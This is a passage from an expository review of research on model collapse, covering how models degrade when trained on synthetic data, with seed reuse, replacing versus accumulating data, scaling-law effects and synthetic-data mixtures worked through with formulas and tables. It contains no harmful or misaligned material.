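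The measure of variety covered 50 kinds of sentence construction. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of these kept 32% of its original variety, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Constructions that depend on context disappeared first. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Anna who called" lasted about four generations on average, compared with almost nine for plain grammatical patterns. The models also lost rare irregular verb forms before common ones. They were writing "wringed" for "wrung" by the third generation but still used "went" in the tenth.

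*Compositionality*, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31. To test whether the early rise came only from the models removing irregularities in human text, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificial text with completely regular grammar. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. A developer who stopped after three generations might conclude that self-training had improved the model's language.

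Some of the evidence is less convincing. Guo and colleagues interpret a fall in the exponent of the word-frequency distribution, from 1.07 to 0.82, as narrowing, but a lower exponent normally means that words are used more evenly. The results for individual constructions are easier to interpret and match what the theory predicts for rare items.

### Repeated random numbers

Liu and Han found that using a fixed random seed can cause rapid collapse, independent of what a model has learned. A *seed* is the starting value a computer uses to produce random numbers, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results. In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, a fixed seed can give every text in a batch the same random numbers. If the researchers reuse the seed for the next generation, its texts get those same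 numbers too.

To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number *x* for each candidate and picks the one with the highest ratio of probability to *x*. A low *x* is therefore lucky. If a token has probability *p*, its chance of winning with a given *x* is

*e*^(−*x*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

A word with a probability of 5% that happens to draw *x* = 0.02 is chosen about 68% of the time. If every text gets its own draw, lucky and unlucky draws cancel out, and the word appears in 5% of texts. If all the texts share the lucky draw, it appears in about 68% of those where it had a 5% chance. If training on these texts then moves the model halfway towards that figure, the word's probability becomes 37%, and with the same draw again it will appear in about 97% of the next generation's texts.

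Liu and Han tested this with StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique. Each result below was measured after three rounds of training on synthetic text.

| Random numbers | Unique four-word sequences |
|---|---|
| Shared by all texts and reused in every generation | 15% |
| Shared by all texts but new in every generation | 95.5% |
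| Different for each text but reused in every generation | 99.8% |
| Different for each text and new in every generation | 99.9% |

With shared and reused random numbers, a single phrase ended up in every text. The phrase still appeared in 46% of texts after Liu and Han gave the damaged model separate random numbers for each one. Six other models also lost most of their variety under the reused seed, but kept it when each text had its own seed.

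This error may have affected published research. The code for *Collapse or Thrive?*, a 2025 paper by Kazdan and colleagues, sent batches of identical prompts with the same seed. In the data released for one of its generations, three quarters of the texts appear 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han do not know how much this changed the paper's results.

Reusing the seed probably does not explain the results of the other language model experiments described here. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which involves no random draws. The GPT-2 experiments by He and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, at which Liu and Han saw no effect from reusing the seed in the two models they tried. Most of Liu and Han's results come from a single chain per model, but the differences are far larger than the variation they saw when they repeated a run.

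Without the repeated numbers, five of their eight models changed only slowly. After three rounds, perplexity was about 1.3 to 2 times its starting value. That slower drift is closer to what the theory predicts from sampling error.

### Do the results depend on unrealistic designs?

Schaeffer and colleagues object that many prominent experiments delete all earlier data after each generation and train only on synthetic data, which no leading developer would do. Critics can add that the models are small and that nobody removes bad examples before training. These criticisms apply to some of the experiments more than others.

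| Experiment | Largest model (parameters) | Rounds of synthetic training | Real data in later rounds | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | 9 | None, or 10% | None |
| Alemohammad and colleagues | Image generators | Up to 19 | None, the original set, or a fresh set | None, or imitation cherry-picking |
| He and colleagues | 8 billion | 4 | None in the main runs | None in the main runs |
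| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 5 | Openings of biographies, in one version | None |
| Guo and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | None | None, random, or by quality |
| Liu and Han | 4 billion | 3 to 8 | Prompts only | By quality |

The objection is valid for the speed of collapse. The fall to 200 words in four rounds occurred in a small model trained only on unchecked output generated at a low temperature. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital's archive would still contain the old human reports, and AI-written ones would arrive gradually. Their 40% figure is therefore not a forecast for hospitals.

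The effect of model size is less clear. A model with 7 billion parameters lost rare constructions and one with 8 billion lost clinical terms, so the problem is not limited to tiny models. However, the leading models of 2026 are much larger and far better at following the facts they are given. All the language experiments also began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human text, and whenever researchers reset the model, they restored that knowledge. The experiments could therefore understate what would happen if the pretraining data became synthetic, even though their small datasets exaggerate other effects.

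The early loss of rare items is a more robust finding. In one version of Guo and colleagues' experiment, a larger model scored the passages and discarded the worst 30%. Compositionality then stayed at 0.48 after ten generations, whereas discarding a random 30% made no difference. Yet irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, compared with 43% without the filter. Selecting clear, consistent passages does not necessarily preserve unusual verbs.

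Real data did not remove every problem either. Bias rose in the biographies even though nearly half of the text in each round was human-written. In the radiology experiment, replacing a quarter of each training set with real reports cut the final model's perplexity on real text from 212 to about 8, close to the first model's roughly 5. The model could again predict what radiologists write, but the reports it generated at a temperature of 0.7 contained only 43 distinct words, fewer than the 62 without any real data.

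## Keeping the original data: replacing against accumulating

Most of the chains that degraded quickly trained only on synthetic data after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, tested how much of the damage came from discarding the original data. It compared *replace*, where each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data, with *accumulate*, where each generation trains on the original data and all the synthetic data so far. The researchers define "collapse" as error that keeps growing from one generation to the next.

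### Stories, molecules and faces

For their language experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories totaling about 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic, but they could still serve as the original data because they came from outside the chain of models. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch.

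The smallest model began with a loss of 1.82 on the original kind of story. By the fourth generation, the loss was 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. After ten generations of replacement it was 2.91, and perplexity had risen from about 6 to 18. Replacement did far worse at a low temperature of 0.3, where the tenth model's loss was 9.85, a perplexity of about 19,000. Accumulation at that temperature kept the fourth model's loss at 1.75. After eight generations of replacement, one larger model wrote the nonsense phrase "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant".

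Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, which could explain its advantage. To test this, the researchers ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic collections grew to match the size of the accumulated ones. The fourth model's loss was 2.18, so the amount of data accounts for about a third of the gap between replacement (2.39) and accumulation (1.74), and most of the rest must come from the content of the data.

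The fall below 1.82 does not show that the synthetic stories taught the models something new. In a run on a fifth of the stories, the first model's loss was 2.56 after one pass through the data. Accumulation lowered the loss to 2.28 by the fourth generation, but three passes through the original stories lowered it to 1.99 with less training.

The second experiment trained GeoDiff, a model that generates three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on 40,000 shapes of drug-like molecules. Nearly all the damage came in the first synthetic round under replacement, while the error stayed roughly constant for eight generations under accumulation.

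The results for pictures of faces were less reassuring. When the data was replaced, the model eventually drew essentially the same face every time. Accumulating data slowed the decline a lot, but the error still rose gradually. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but seemed to have lost glasses and other accessories. The same model reproduced glasses and hats accurately when the researchers gave it real photographs to compress and reconstruct, so it could still represent these details. But it rarely generated them, even though every original photograph was still in its training set.

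### Why the error stops growing

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, building on an earlier analysis of replacement by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues. Imagine predicting a house's price from 10 features, where the true price is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with a variance of 1. Someone collects 111 examples and estimates the weights by least squares. Because of the noise, the estimates are slightly wrong. On new houses, this adds an average squared error of

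σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) = 1 × 10/(111 − 10 − 1) = 0.1

where σ² is the variance of the noise, *d* is the number of features and *T* is the number of examples. The figure leaves out the noise in the new prices themselves, which no model could predict.

The fitted model then produces new prices for the same 111 houses, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model trains on those prices. The noise in round *i* would by itself cause an error *eᵢ*. These errors are independent, and each adds 0.1 to the average squared error.

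Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds its own:

model *n* = truth + *e₁* + *e₂* + … + *eₙ*

The average squares of independent errors add up, so the total is 0.1 × *n*. After ten fits it is 1.0.

Accumulation works differently. Every batch contains the same houses, so fitting all the batches together gives the average of the weights that each batch would give separately. The first *n* − 1 batches average out to model *n* − 1, because that is how model *n* − 1 was fitted. The newest batch on its own would give model *n* − 1 plus the new error *eₙ*. Averaging all *n* batches therefore gives

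model *n* = model (*n* − 1) + *eₙ*/*n*

and, going back to the start,

model *n* = truth + *e₁* + *e₂*/2 + *e₃*/3 + … + *eₙ*/*n*

The squares of these fractions are 1/4, 1/9 and so on. After ten fits, the error is 0.1 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100), or about 0.155. The infinite sum is π²/6, about 1.645, so the error never exceeds 0.1645.

Replacement with growing synthetic sets falls in between. If model *i* trains on *i* × 111 examples, all from its predecessor, it adds 0.1/*i* to the error. After ten fits, the error is 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 0.29. This sum grows slowly but without limit. The last column below shows the error if every example in the accumulated set were real.

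| Number of fits | Replace | Replace, with growing synthetic sets | Accumulate | As much data as accumulate, all real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |
| Long-run limit | None | None | 0.164 | 0 |

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but it doesn't make synthetic data as good as real data. After ten fits, the accumulated set contains 1,110 examples. If all of them were real, the error would be about 17 times smaller. The first model's error, *e₁*, remains in full in every later model because all the synthetic examples derive from the same 111 real ones.

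Bell curves behave in much the same way. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, proved that with *M* samples per generation, accumulation leaves an average long-run variance of

σ² × sin(π/√*M*)/(π/√*M*)

With 100 samples, accumulating data preserves 98.4% of the original variance, and the expected squared drift of the mean levels off at 1.6% of that variance. Replacing the data typically left 36% of the variance after 100 generations, and the drift kept growing.

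### Errors that accumulation does not stop

These calculations assume that each round's errors are random. Suppose each model's output is also shifted in the same direction by a small amount *b*. Under accumulation, the bias after *n* fits is *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which is about 1.9*b* after ten fits and 4.2*b* after 100. This is much less than the 9*b* and 99*b* under replacement, but the bias still grows without limit.

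This may be why the face generator's error rose slowly, for example if it blurred every batch slightly, though Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave the cause open. Kazdan and colleagues found a similar exception in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps together. Each round blurs the data a little. With the simplest choice of bump width, the error can keep growing very slowly even if all the data accumulate, but a more careful choice prevents this.

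A systematic error does more harm when a lot of synthetic data is added at once. If each round adds twice as much synthetic data as the whole existing collection, the newest batch always makes up two thirds of the total. The bias then grows by two thirds of *b* every round instead of by a shrinking fraction. In an early experiment by Martínez and colleagues, a model deteriorated quickly despite accumulation. According to Gerstgrasser and colleagues, this seemed to happen only when each round added synthetic data at that rate. The model and the dataset were also different, so the rate may not be the whole explanation.

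### A fixed training budget

If every generation adds an equal batch of data, the hundredth model under accumulation trains on 100 times as much data as the first. If AI output grows faster than developers' computing power, they may be unable to train on all of it. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a third regime, in which all the data are kept but each model trains on a random subset of fixed size. The tenth model's subset is about 10% original data, and the hundredth model's is about 1%.

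They tried this in five settings: fitting bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, training small language models on TinyStories, and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 models on about 12,500 examples from Nvidia. In all five, the loss on real data was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. The loss usually levelled off instead of growing without limit.

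The error levels off even as the share of original data falls towards zero, because the collection changes less with each new batch. Each batch is a smaller part of the total than the last, and many of the synthetic examples come from early models that were still close to the original data. For the mean of a bell curve, the squared error levels off at about 2.9 times the first model's with a fixed budget, compared with 1.6 times if every model trains on the whole collection. The fixed budget raises the error because each model trains on only a sample of the collection, and its sampling errors then enter the collection through the data it generates.

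### Can one real example prevent collapse?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, proves that one example from outside may be enough to prevent collapse, depending on the model and on where the example comes from. King's College London made a stronger claim in its press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". In June 2026, Caswell (2026) reported in *The internet is full of AI slop*, on the technology site Tom's Guide, that the research suggests tiny amounts of human data may stop AI from degrading itself.

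The result rests on several assumptions. The models belong to the *exponential families*, a class that includes bell curves, coin flips and many other standard distributions. Fitting such a model depends only on a few averages of the data. Each model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means using the parameters that make its training data most probable. Each trains on *M* new samples from the previous model and *m* examples from an outside source, and no data are kept from earlier rounds.

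The "one data point" is therefore one outside example in every round of training. Accounts such as Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* describe adding a single human-made data point to a model's training data, so readers can easily miss that the addition is repeated.

Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the model will have each possible set of parameters θ in the long run. For large *M*, the probability is proportional to

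*e*^(−2*m* × *D*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outside source and a model with parameters θ. If there are no outside examples, *m* is zero and nothing pulls the model towards the truth. With even one, parameters far from the truth become unlikely. The number of synthetic samples, *M*, does not appear in the formula at all.

The formula also shows how weak this protection is, because it has the same form as the uncertainty left after seeing only 2*m* real examples. The mean of a bell curve with a known variance makes this concrete. Each round, the new mean keeps a share *M*/(*M* + *m*) of the old error and adds random noise with a variance of σ²/(*M* + *m*). In the long run the expected squared error, *V*, stops changing, so

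*V* = (*M*/(*M* + *m*))² × *V* + σ²/(*M* + *m*)

If *M* is much larger than *m*, the solution is about σ²/(2*m*). With one real example per round, that is σ²/2, the variance of an average of two real measurements. The chain doesn't collapse, but its mean is typically off by about 0.7 standard deviations. With a million synthetic samples per round, the error would take hundreds of thousands of rounds to grow that large, so the single real example makes little difference in realistic chains.

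Rare cases would gain even less. If a chain has lost an event that occurs in 1% of real data, adding one real example per round would bring it back only once every 100 rounds on average. With 100 synthetic samples per round, the event would then have about an even chance of disappearing again within two rounds.

Jangjoo and colleagues also studied regularisation, which favours some parameter values over others before the model sees any data. It prevents collapse in some models but not all. In one example, a model of random counts, the average count still fell to zero despite a mild preference for small values, whereas outside data prevented this. They caution that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, so the theory may not apply to them. According to King's College London, the team saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple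 kind of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

### When real data keep arriving

A chain's error can fall to zero, rather than only stay bounded, if the chain keeps its old data and continues to receive new real data. For a bell curve, a fixed share of real examples in each batch is enough, and Turgeman and Tirer also worked out the exact condition. It depends on how large a share of the whole collection the newly arrived real examples make up in each round. The error eventually falls to zero if the sum of these shares over all rounds grows without limit, and otherwise stays above some positive level.

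If all batches are the same size, batch *t* makes up about 1/*t* of the collection when it arrives. A constant 1% of real data per batch gives a total of 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model eventually recovers the truth. The real share can even shrink if it does so slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/ln *t*. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*t*, falling from 10% in the hundredth batch to 1% in the ten-thousandth, the total is finite and some error remains forever.

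"Eventually" can be a very long time when most of each batch is synthetic. If no new real data arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times the first model's, however large the synthetic batches are. Turgeman and Tirer saw a similar pattern in an image generator trained on small pictures. When they added only synthetic images, its quality never improved on the first model's but did not get steadily worse. Every run with some new real images improved.

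### How much human data would guarantee stability?

Other researchers conclude that much more real data is needed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a sufficiently high ratio of real data is critical for stability, and Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculate a ratio that would guarantee it. Their theory covers training errors that don't average out and models that generate text at any temperature, neither of which the single-example result covers.

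An earlier bound, which two of the same researchers had published in 2025, measured the gap between a model and the human data by ordinary straight-line distance. That distance is misleading when there are many possible outputs. Suppose one model spreads its probability evenly over half of a 10,000-word vocabulary, and another over the other half. They have no words in common, yet the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use the *Fisher–Rao distance* instead:

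distance = arccos(Σ √(*pᵢ* × *qᵢ*))

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the probabilities that the two models give to word *i*. For the two models with no words in common, the sum is zero and the distance is π/2, the largest possible value.

By this stricter measure, a guarantee requires much more human data. At a temperature of 1 and with nearly perfect training, the condition simplifies to roughly

human examples per synthetic example ≥ 2/δ²

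where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome. A fair coin would need eight human examples for every synthetic one. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1%, the figure is 20,000, and for a language with many rare words it would be astronomical.

The paper presents this ratio as a minimum, but the theorem proves only that it is enough, not that chains with less human data collapse. For bell curves, Turgeman and Tirer proved that any fixed share of human data is enough in the long run. The bound is better evidence of how hard it is to guarantee that rare outcomes are preserved than of how much human data a developer needs.

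### How much weight real data should get

Sometimes a developer cannot keep the original data. For example, a privacy law may require a company to delete customers' records after a certain time, while new customers continue to supply new ones. In *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, He, Xu and Cheng (2025) studied how much weight real data should get when each model in a chain trains on a new batch of it and on the previous model's output.

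If the two batches are the same size, the best weight for the real data is about 61.8%, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For estimating a mean, a short calculation shows where this comes from. If there are *k* synthetic examples for each real one, the best weight *w* satisfies

*kw*² + *w* = 1

For *k* = 1, the solution is 0.618. The table gives the long-run squared error relative to that of a model that uses only the latest real batch.

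| Synthetic examples per real one | Error with all examples weighted equally | Best total weight for real data | Error with best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 61.8% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 9.5% | 0.095 |

When the real and synthetic batches are the same size, choosing the best weight makes little difference to the error. When synthetic examples outnumber real ones by 100 to 1, weighting every example equally gives the real data a weight of 1%, and the error is about five times larger than it would be with the best weight. He, Xu and Cheng prove more generally that equal weighting is never optimal and can be arbitrarily inefficient.

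Synthetic data reduce the error here because they preserve some information from real batches that no longer exist. A developer who could keep all the real batches would do better, since averaging 100 of them would give an error of 0.01. The method also requires the developer to know which examples are synthetic. He, Xu and Cheng point to watermarks and detection tools, but Turgeman and Tirer consider perfect separation unrealistic.

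The best weights also depend on the assumption that the model's output has no systematic error. If the output is biased by *b* in every round, the long-run bias is *b*(1 − *w*)/*w*. That is about 0.6*b* with a weight of 61.8% on real data, but 9.5*b* with a weight of 9.5%. A developer who suspects that a model has a consistent bias should therefore give real data much more weight than the table lists.

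## How large a share of synthetic data a model can take

Published findings seem to conflict on how much synthetic text a developer can mix with human text before a model trained on the mixture gets worse. A theoretical result from 2025 implies that even 0.1% can do harm, while researchers at Meta found in the same year that a mixture with about 30% synthetic text often worked best.

### Scaling laws

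Researchers fit *scaling laws*, the formulas for how loss falls with more training data, to the results of many training runs. For a model of fixed size, a common form is

loss = *E* + *B*/*D*^β

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *B*, β and *E* are numbers estimated from the runs. *E* is the part of the loss that more data can't remove. Suppose *E* is 2, the rest of the loss is 1 at a billion tokens, and every tenfold increase in data halves that rest. The loss is then 3 at a billion tokens, 2.5 at ten billion and 2.25 at 100 billion.

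These formulas can be very accurate. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The formula's predictions for 200 billion tokens were off by only 0.41% on average.

Synthetic data could slow the fall in loss or raise the level where it stops. A small trial run might not reveal a higher final level, because the difference is hard to detect until the rest of the loss is small.

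### Why a tiny share can limit improvement

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a dataset that grows without limit while its synthetic share stays constant. Their simplest setting is linear regression, as in the earlier example of predicting a house's price from 10 features. The real prices follow the correct rule plus random noise. The synthetic prices follow a slightly different rule, plus noise of their own. When examples greatly outnumber features, the average squared error on real houses is roughly

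σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where σ² and *d* are the noise variance and the number of features, as before, *n* is the total number of examples and *p* is the synthetic share. The mismatch, *c*², is the average squared difference between the prices that the two rules give for the same house.

The first term is ordinary random error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not depend on *n*, so adding data does not reduce it. With enough data, the fitted rule settles on a weighted average of the two rules. If 10% of the examples are synthetic, it lies a tenth of the way from the correct rule to the wrong one, and the squared error is a hundredth of *c*².

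The table applies the formula to 10 features and a noise variance of 1. The last two columns show the number of examples at which the permanent error is as large as the random error.

| Synthetic share | Permanent error if *c* = 1 | Examples needed if *c* = 1 | Examples needed if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

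Dohmatob and colleagues call this effect *strong model collapse* and write that a synthetic share of 1 in 1,000 can cause it. The 2024 preprint of *Strong Model Collapse* gave 1% as its example, and some later papers still quote that figure. Any constant share leaves some permanent error, so neither number is a threshold. However, the table shows that a very small share may matter only with an enormous dataset.

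The same synthetic data can therefore help a small project and harm a large one. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and a tenth of the final dataset is synthetic. With 900 real sales, adding 100 synthetic ones lowers the error from about 0.011 to 0.010. With 900,000 real sales, adding 100,000 synthetic ones raises the error from about 0.00001 to 0.00011.

This argument applies to bad data from any source, not only from models, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the real data. The same formula would apply if a tenth of the pain scores in a dataset came from doctors who consistently rated pain too low.

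The result is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's proof that a chain of bell curves can recover the truth with a constant share of real data, because each model in their chains learns from a growing collection of real examples and the mismatch shrinks over time. It also fits the finding by Kazdan and colleagues that loss usually levels off when data accumulate over generations, because loss can level off at a higher value than real data alone would give.

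### Can a developer mix the data more cleverly?

Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces their effective share, but the permanent error disappears only if that share falls to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a more elaborate method, which fits a model to the mixture, replaces the synthetic prices with that model's predictions, and repeats the process to gradually improve the synthetic data.

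In simulations with equal amounts of real and synthetic data, five rounds of the method restored the normal rate of improvement, but the model still did worse than one trained only on the real half. The method also requires the developer to know which examples are real, and a developer who knows this could more simply discard the synthetic ones.

### Evidence from small language models

To test the theory on text, Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on BabiStories, a reproduction of the TinyStories collection. The model then wrote its own versions from the same prompts. The researchers trained new models on mixtures in which the synthetic share ranged from zero to 100%. The smallest nonzero share was 0.1%.

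Even moderate shares of synthetic data slowed the fall in loss. Dohmatob and colleagues predict from theory that the loss will eventually stop falling, or at least fall very slowly, but these runs did not show this. Another AI model wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests a mismatch between two sources of text, not the difference between human and AI writing.

They also asked whether synthetic data harm larger models less. In theory, the answer depends on the *interpolation threshold*, the point at which a model is just large enough to fit every training example exactly. Below that size, synthetic data that differ substantially from real data generally harm larger models more. Above it, the harm may decrease as models get larger, but it does not disappear. The theory uses a simplified neural network in which only the final layer is trained.

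Three versions of GPT-2, with 124, 166 and 204 million parameters, showed a similar reversal when they trained only on synthetic stories. The larger models had lower loss below about 10 billion tokens, and the smaller ones did better above about 30 billion. This matches the theory only loosely, because even the largest model had seen about 50 tokens per parameter at 10 billion tokens, so comparing token and parameter counts would not have predicted where the reversal occurred.

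### What a missing tail does to a scaling law

Synthetic data can also be accurate but incomplete, rather than wrong as in the regression example. Dohmatob and several of the same colleagues had earlier described model collapse as a change in scaling laws, in which larger training sets stop helping as the data become more synthetic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* attributes this change to missing rare events, which a low temperature can keep out of the text used to train the next model.

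A hypothetical quiz shows the mechanism. It draws 90% of its questions from 1,000 common facts, 9% from 10,000 uncommon facts and 1% from 100,000 rare facts. Within each group, every fact is equally likely to come up. A model learns a fact after seeing it once. Facts appear in the real training data as often as they do in the quiz, but the synthetic data omit the rare ones. The table shows the share of questions the model gets wrong.

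| Training examples | All real | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 1 million | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | Below 0.0001% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | Below 0.0001% | Below 0.0001% | 1.0% |

With 10,000 examples, the omission has no visible effect, because even a model trained with real data has learned hardly any rare facts. With more examples, the model trained only on synthetic data stops improving while the others continue to improve.

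When synthetic data only leave something out, as in the middle column, a constant share of real data eventually supplies it. The model with 10% real data needs about ten times as many examples to learn the rare facts. But if the synthetic data contradict the real data, as in the regression example, their influence remains however large the dataset becomes.

### Rewritten web pages and generated textbooks

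Kang and colleagues tested mixtures on a much larger scale. They trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without quality filtering. Mistral 7B wrote three kinds of synthetic text:

- web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
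- textbooks, for which the model drew up an outline from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone

The researchers measured loss on Wikipedia articles and 14 collections of English text, including books, medical papers and film subtitles. The table compares models with a billion parameters against the same model trained only on web text.

| Synthetic text | One third of the mixture | Two thirds | All of it |
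|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages, either style | Better | Better, by a similar amount | No significant advantage |
| Generated textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens | Worse | Much worse |

With large training budgets, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained on mixtures also did better than models trained only on the same kind of synthetic text.

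To find the best share of synthetic data more precisely, Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models. For Wikipedia-style pages, the best share was consistently around 30%. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% to 30% as the models and datasets grew. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose in larger ones. These figures are approximate. The search tested ten shares, none between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figures are partly interpolated.

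In Kang and colleagues' experiments, larger models tolerated less synthetic text. With the data fixed at 50 billion tokens, training on two thirds rewritten text became slightly worse than training on one third as models grew, and the benefit of adding synthetic textbooks seemed to shrink. This trend is in the same direction as the theoretical concern about larger models, though the largest model they trained was small by current standards.

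A more capable generator did not always produce better training data. Text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but using a model with 70 billion brought no further improvement. For the Wikipedia style, the 70-billion model's text was consistently worse training data than the 8-billion model's.

AI companies also train their own models on synthetic text. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft introduced textbook-style data into the pretraining of production models with its Phi series. In its Phi-4 report, Microsoft argued that such data particularly improve reasoning once extra web text brings diminishing returns, but acknowledged weaker factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up claims. Meta used synthetic reasoning data for Llama 4 in a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

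### Why theory and experiment disagree

Kang and colleagues argue that their results contradict some claims about model collapse. They estimated the loss each mixture would approach with unlimited data and model size, and web text alone had the highest estimated loss. If these estimates are right, adding synthetic data lowers the final loss, whereas strong model collapse would raise it.

That estimate is weak evidence, because it extrapolates far beyond anything the researchers trained. It also ranks pure textbooks ahead of web text, although models trained only on textbooks did much worse in the actual runs. The measured improvements from rewritten text are more convincing, and they don't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as the dataset grows without limit. Real training budgets are finite, and as the house-price example showed, synthetic data can help until the dataset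 is large enough for the mismatch to dominate.

The mismatch is probably smaller for rewritten pages than for textbooks, because the generator works from a source text. One page in the study advertised a cooling unit for a Porsche. The Wikipedia-style version was an orderly article that kept nearly all the facts. The question-and-answer version was less reliable. The original phrase "bolts in stock location" meant that the unit attaches where the original part was, but the model misread "bolts" as a noun and generated a question about where the bolts would go.

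The textbook method adds another step, and the generator has to supply most of the content from memory. One outline, for a book about the Baltimore Orioles baseball team, listed the team's two main training fields as Ed Smith Stadium and "the Gulf Coast League", which is a league. A chapter written from that outline would have started with that mistake. In this case, the data further from ground truth was also worse for training, but the two methods differed in style and purpose too, so distance may not be the only reason.

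Kang and colleagues say that the results for synthetic textbooks largely fit the predictions of model collapse. The results do show that synthetic data can raise the loss, but the harm changes differently with dataset size. Strong model collapse becomes more visible as the dataset grows, whereas adding one third synthetic textbooks hurt in small runs and helped after about 20 billion tokens.

Another difference is that the theorem assumes the real data comes from the same distribution as the test. Unfiltered web text, which is full of menus, advertisements and broken sentences, differs from the books and papers in the tests. If web text and rewritten text differ from the test data in unrelated ways, a mixture can match it better than either source alone. For example, if the rewritten text's squared mismatch is twice that of web text, the best mixture in the regression model is one third rewritten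 text, and its permanent error is one third lower than that of web text alone.

Nobody has measured those mismatches for real language models, so the agreement with the best share in the experiments may be a coincidence. Kang and colleagues did compare word frequencies, and found that web text was closer to the test collections than synthetic text was and had a slightly wider vocabulary. The benefit of rewriting must therefore come from something else, such as clearer sentences. Careful filtering of the web text might provide part of that benefit, but a comparison with unfiltered pages cannot show whether it does.

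The experiments also covered only one round of synthetic training, and the researchers judged the models mainly by average loss. They didn't test whether the models lost rare knowledge or what would happen if those models were used to generate the next training set.

### Ignoring the words a model already expects

Instead of limiting the synthetic share, a developer can change how the model learns from it. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, start from the observation that a language model tends to be more confident about its own text than about text it has not seen. Their method, *truncated cross-entropy*, skips the tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence:

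- if *p* is at or below a threshold γ, the loss is −ln *p*, as usual
- if *p* is above γ, the loss is zero

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. With a threshold of 0.9, a token that the model predicted with a probability of 0.95 has no effect on training. In ordinary training, its loss would be only 0.05, but synthetic text contains many such tokens, and together they push the model further towards its existing predictions. Skipping them gives the less predictable tokens more influence. The method does not require synthetic text to be labelled.

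Shabgahi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a bell curve that narrows in every generation. If the next model is fitted without the values nearest the mean, the remaining values have a larger variance, which can offset the narrowing. For example, leaving out everything within a tenth of a standard deviation of the mean removes about 8% of the values and raises the variance by about 9%, which would almost exactly cancel an 8% loss of variance per generation.

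The right threshold depends on the amount of narrowing. In the simulation, a threshold of 0.85 greatly delayed the collapse, while 0.80 made the variance grow out of control.

The researchers tested the method on small Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models over six stages of fine-tuning. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole previous dataset, and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to 50%, then 33%, and eventually about 17%. In one test, they gave the model the beginning of a passage with a true and a false continuation, and counted how often it assigned the true one a higher probability.

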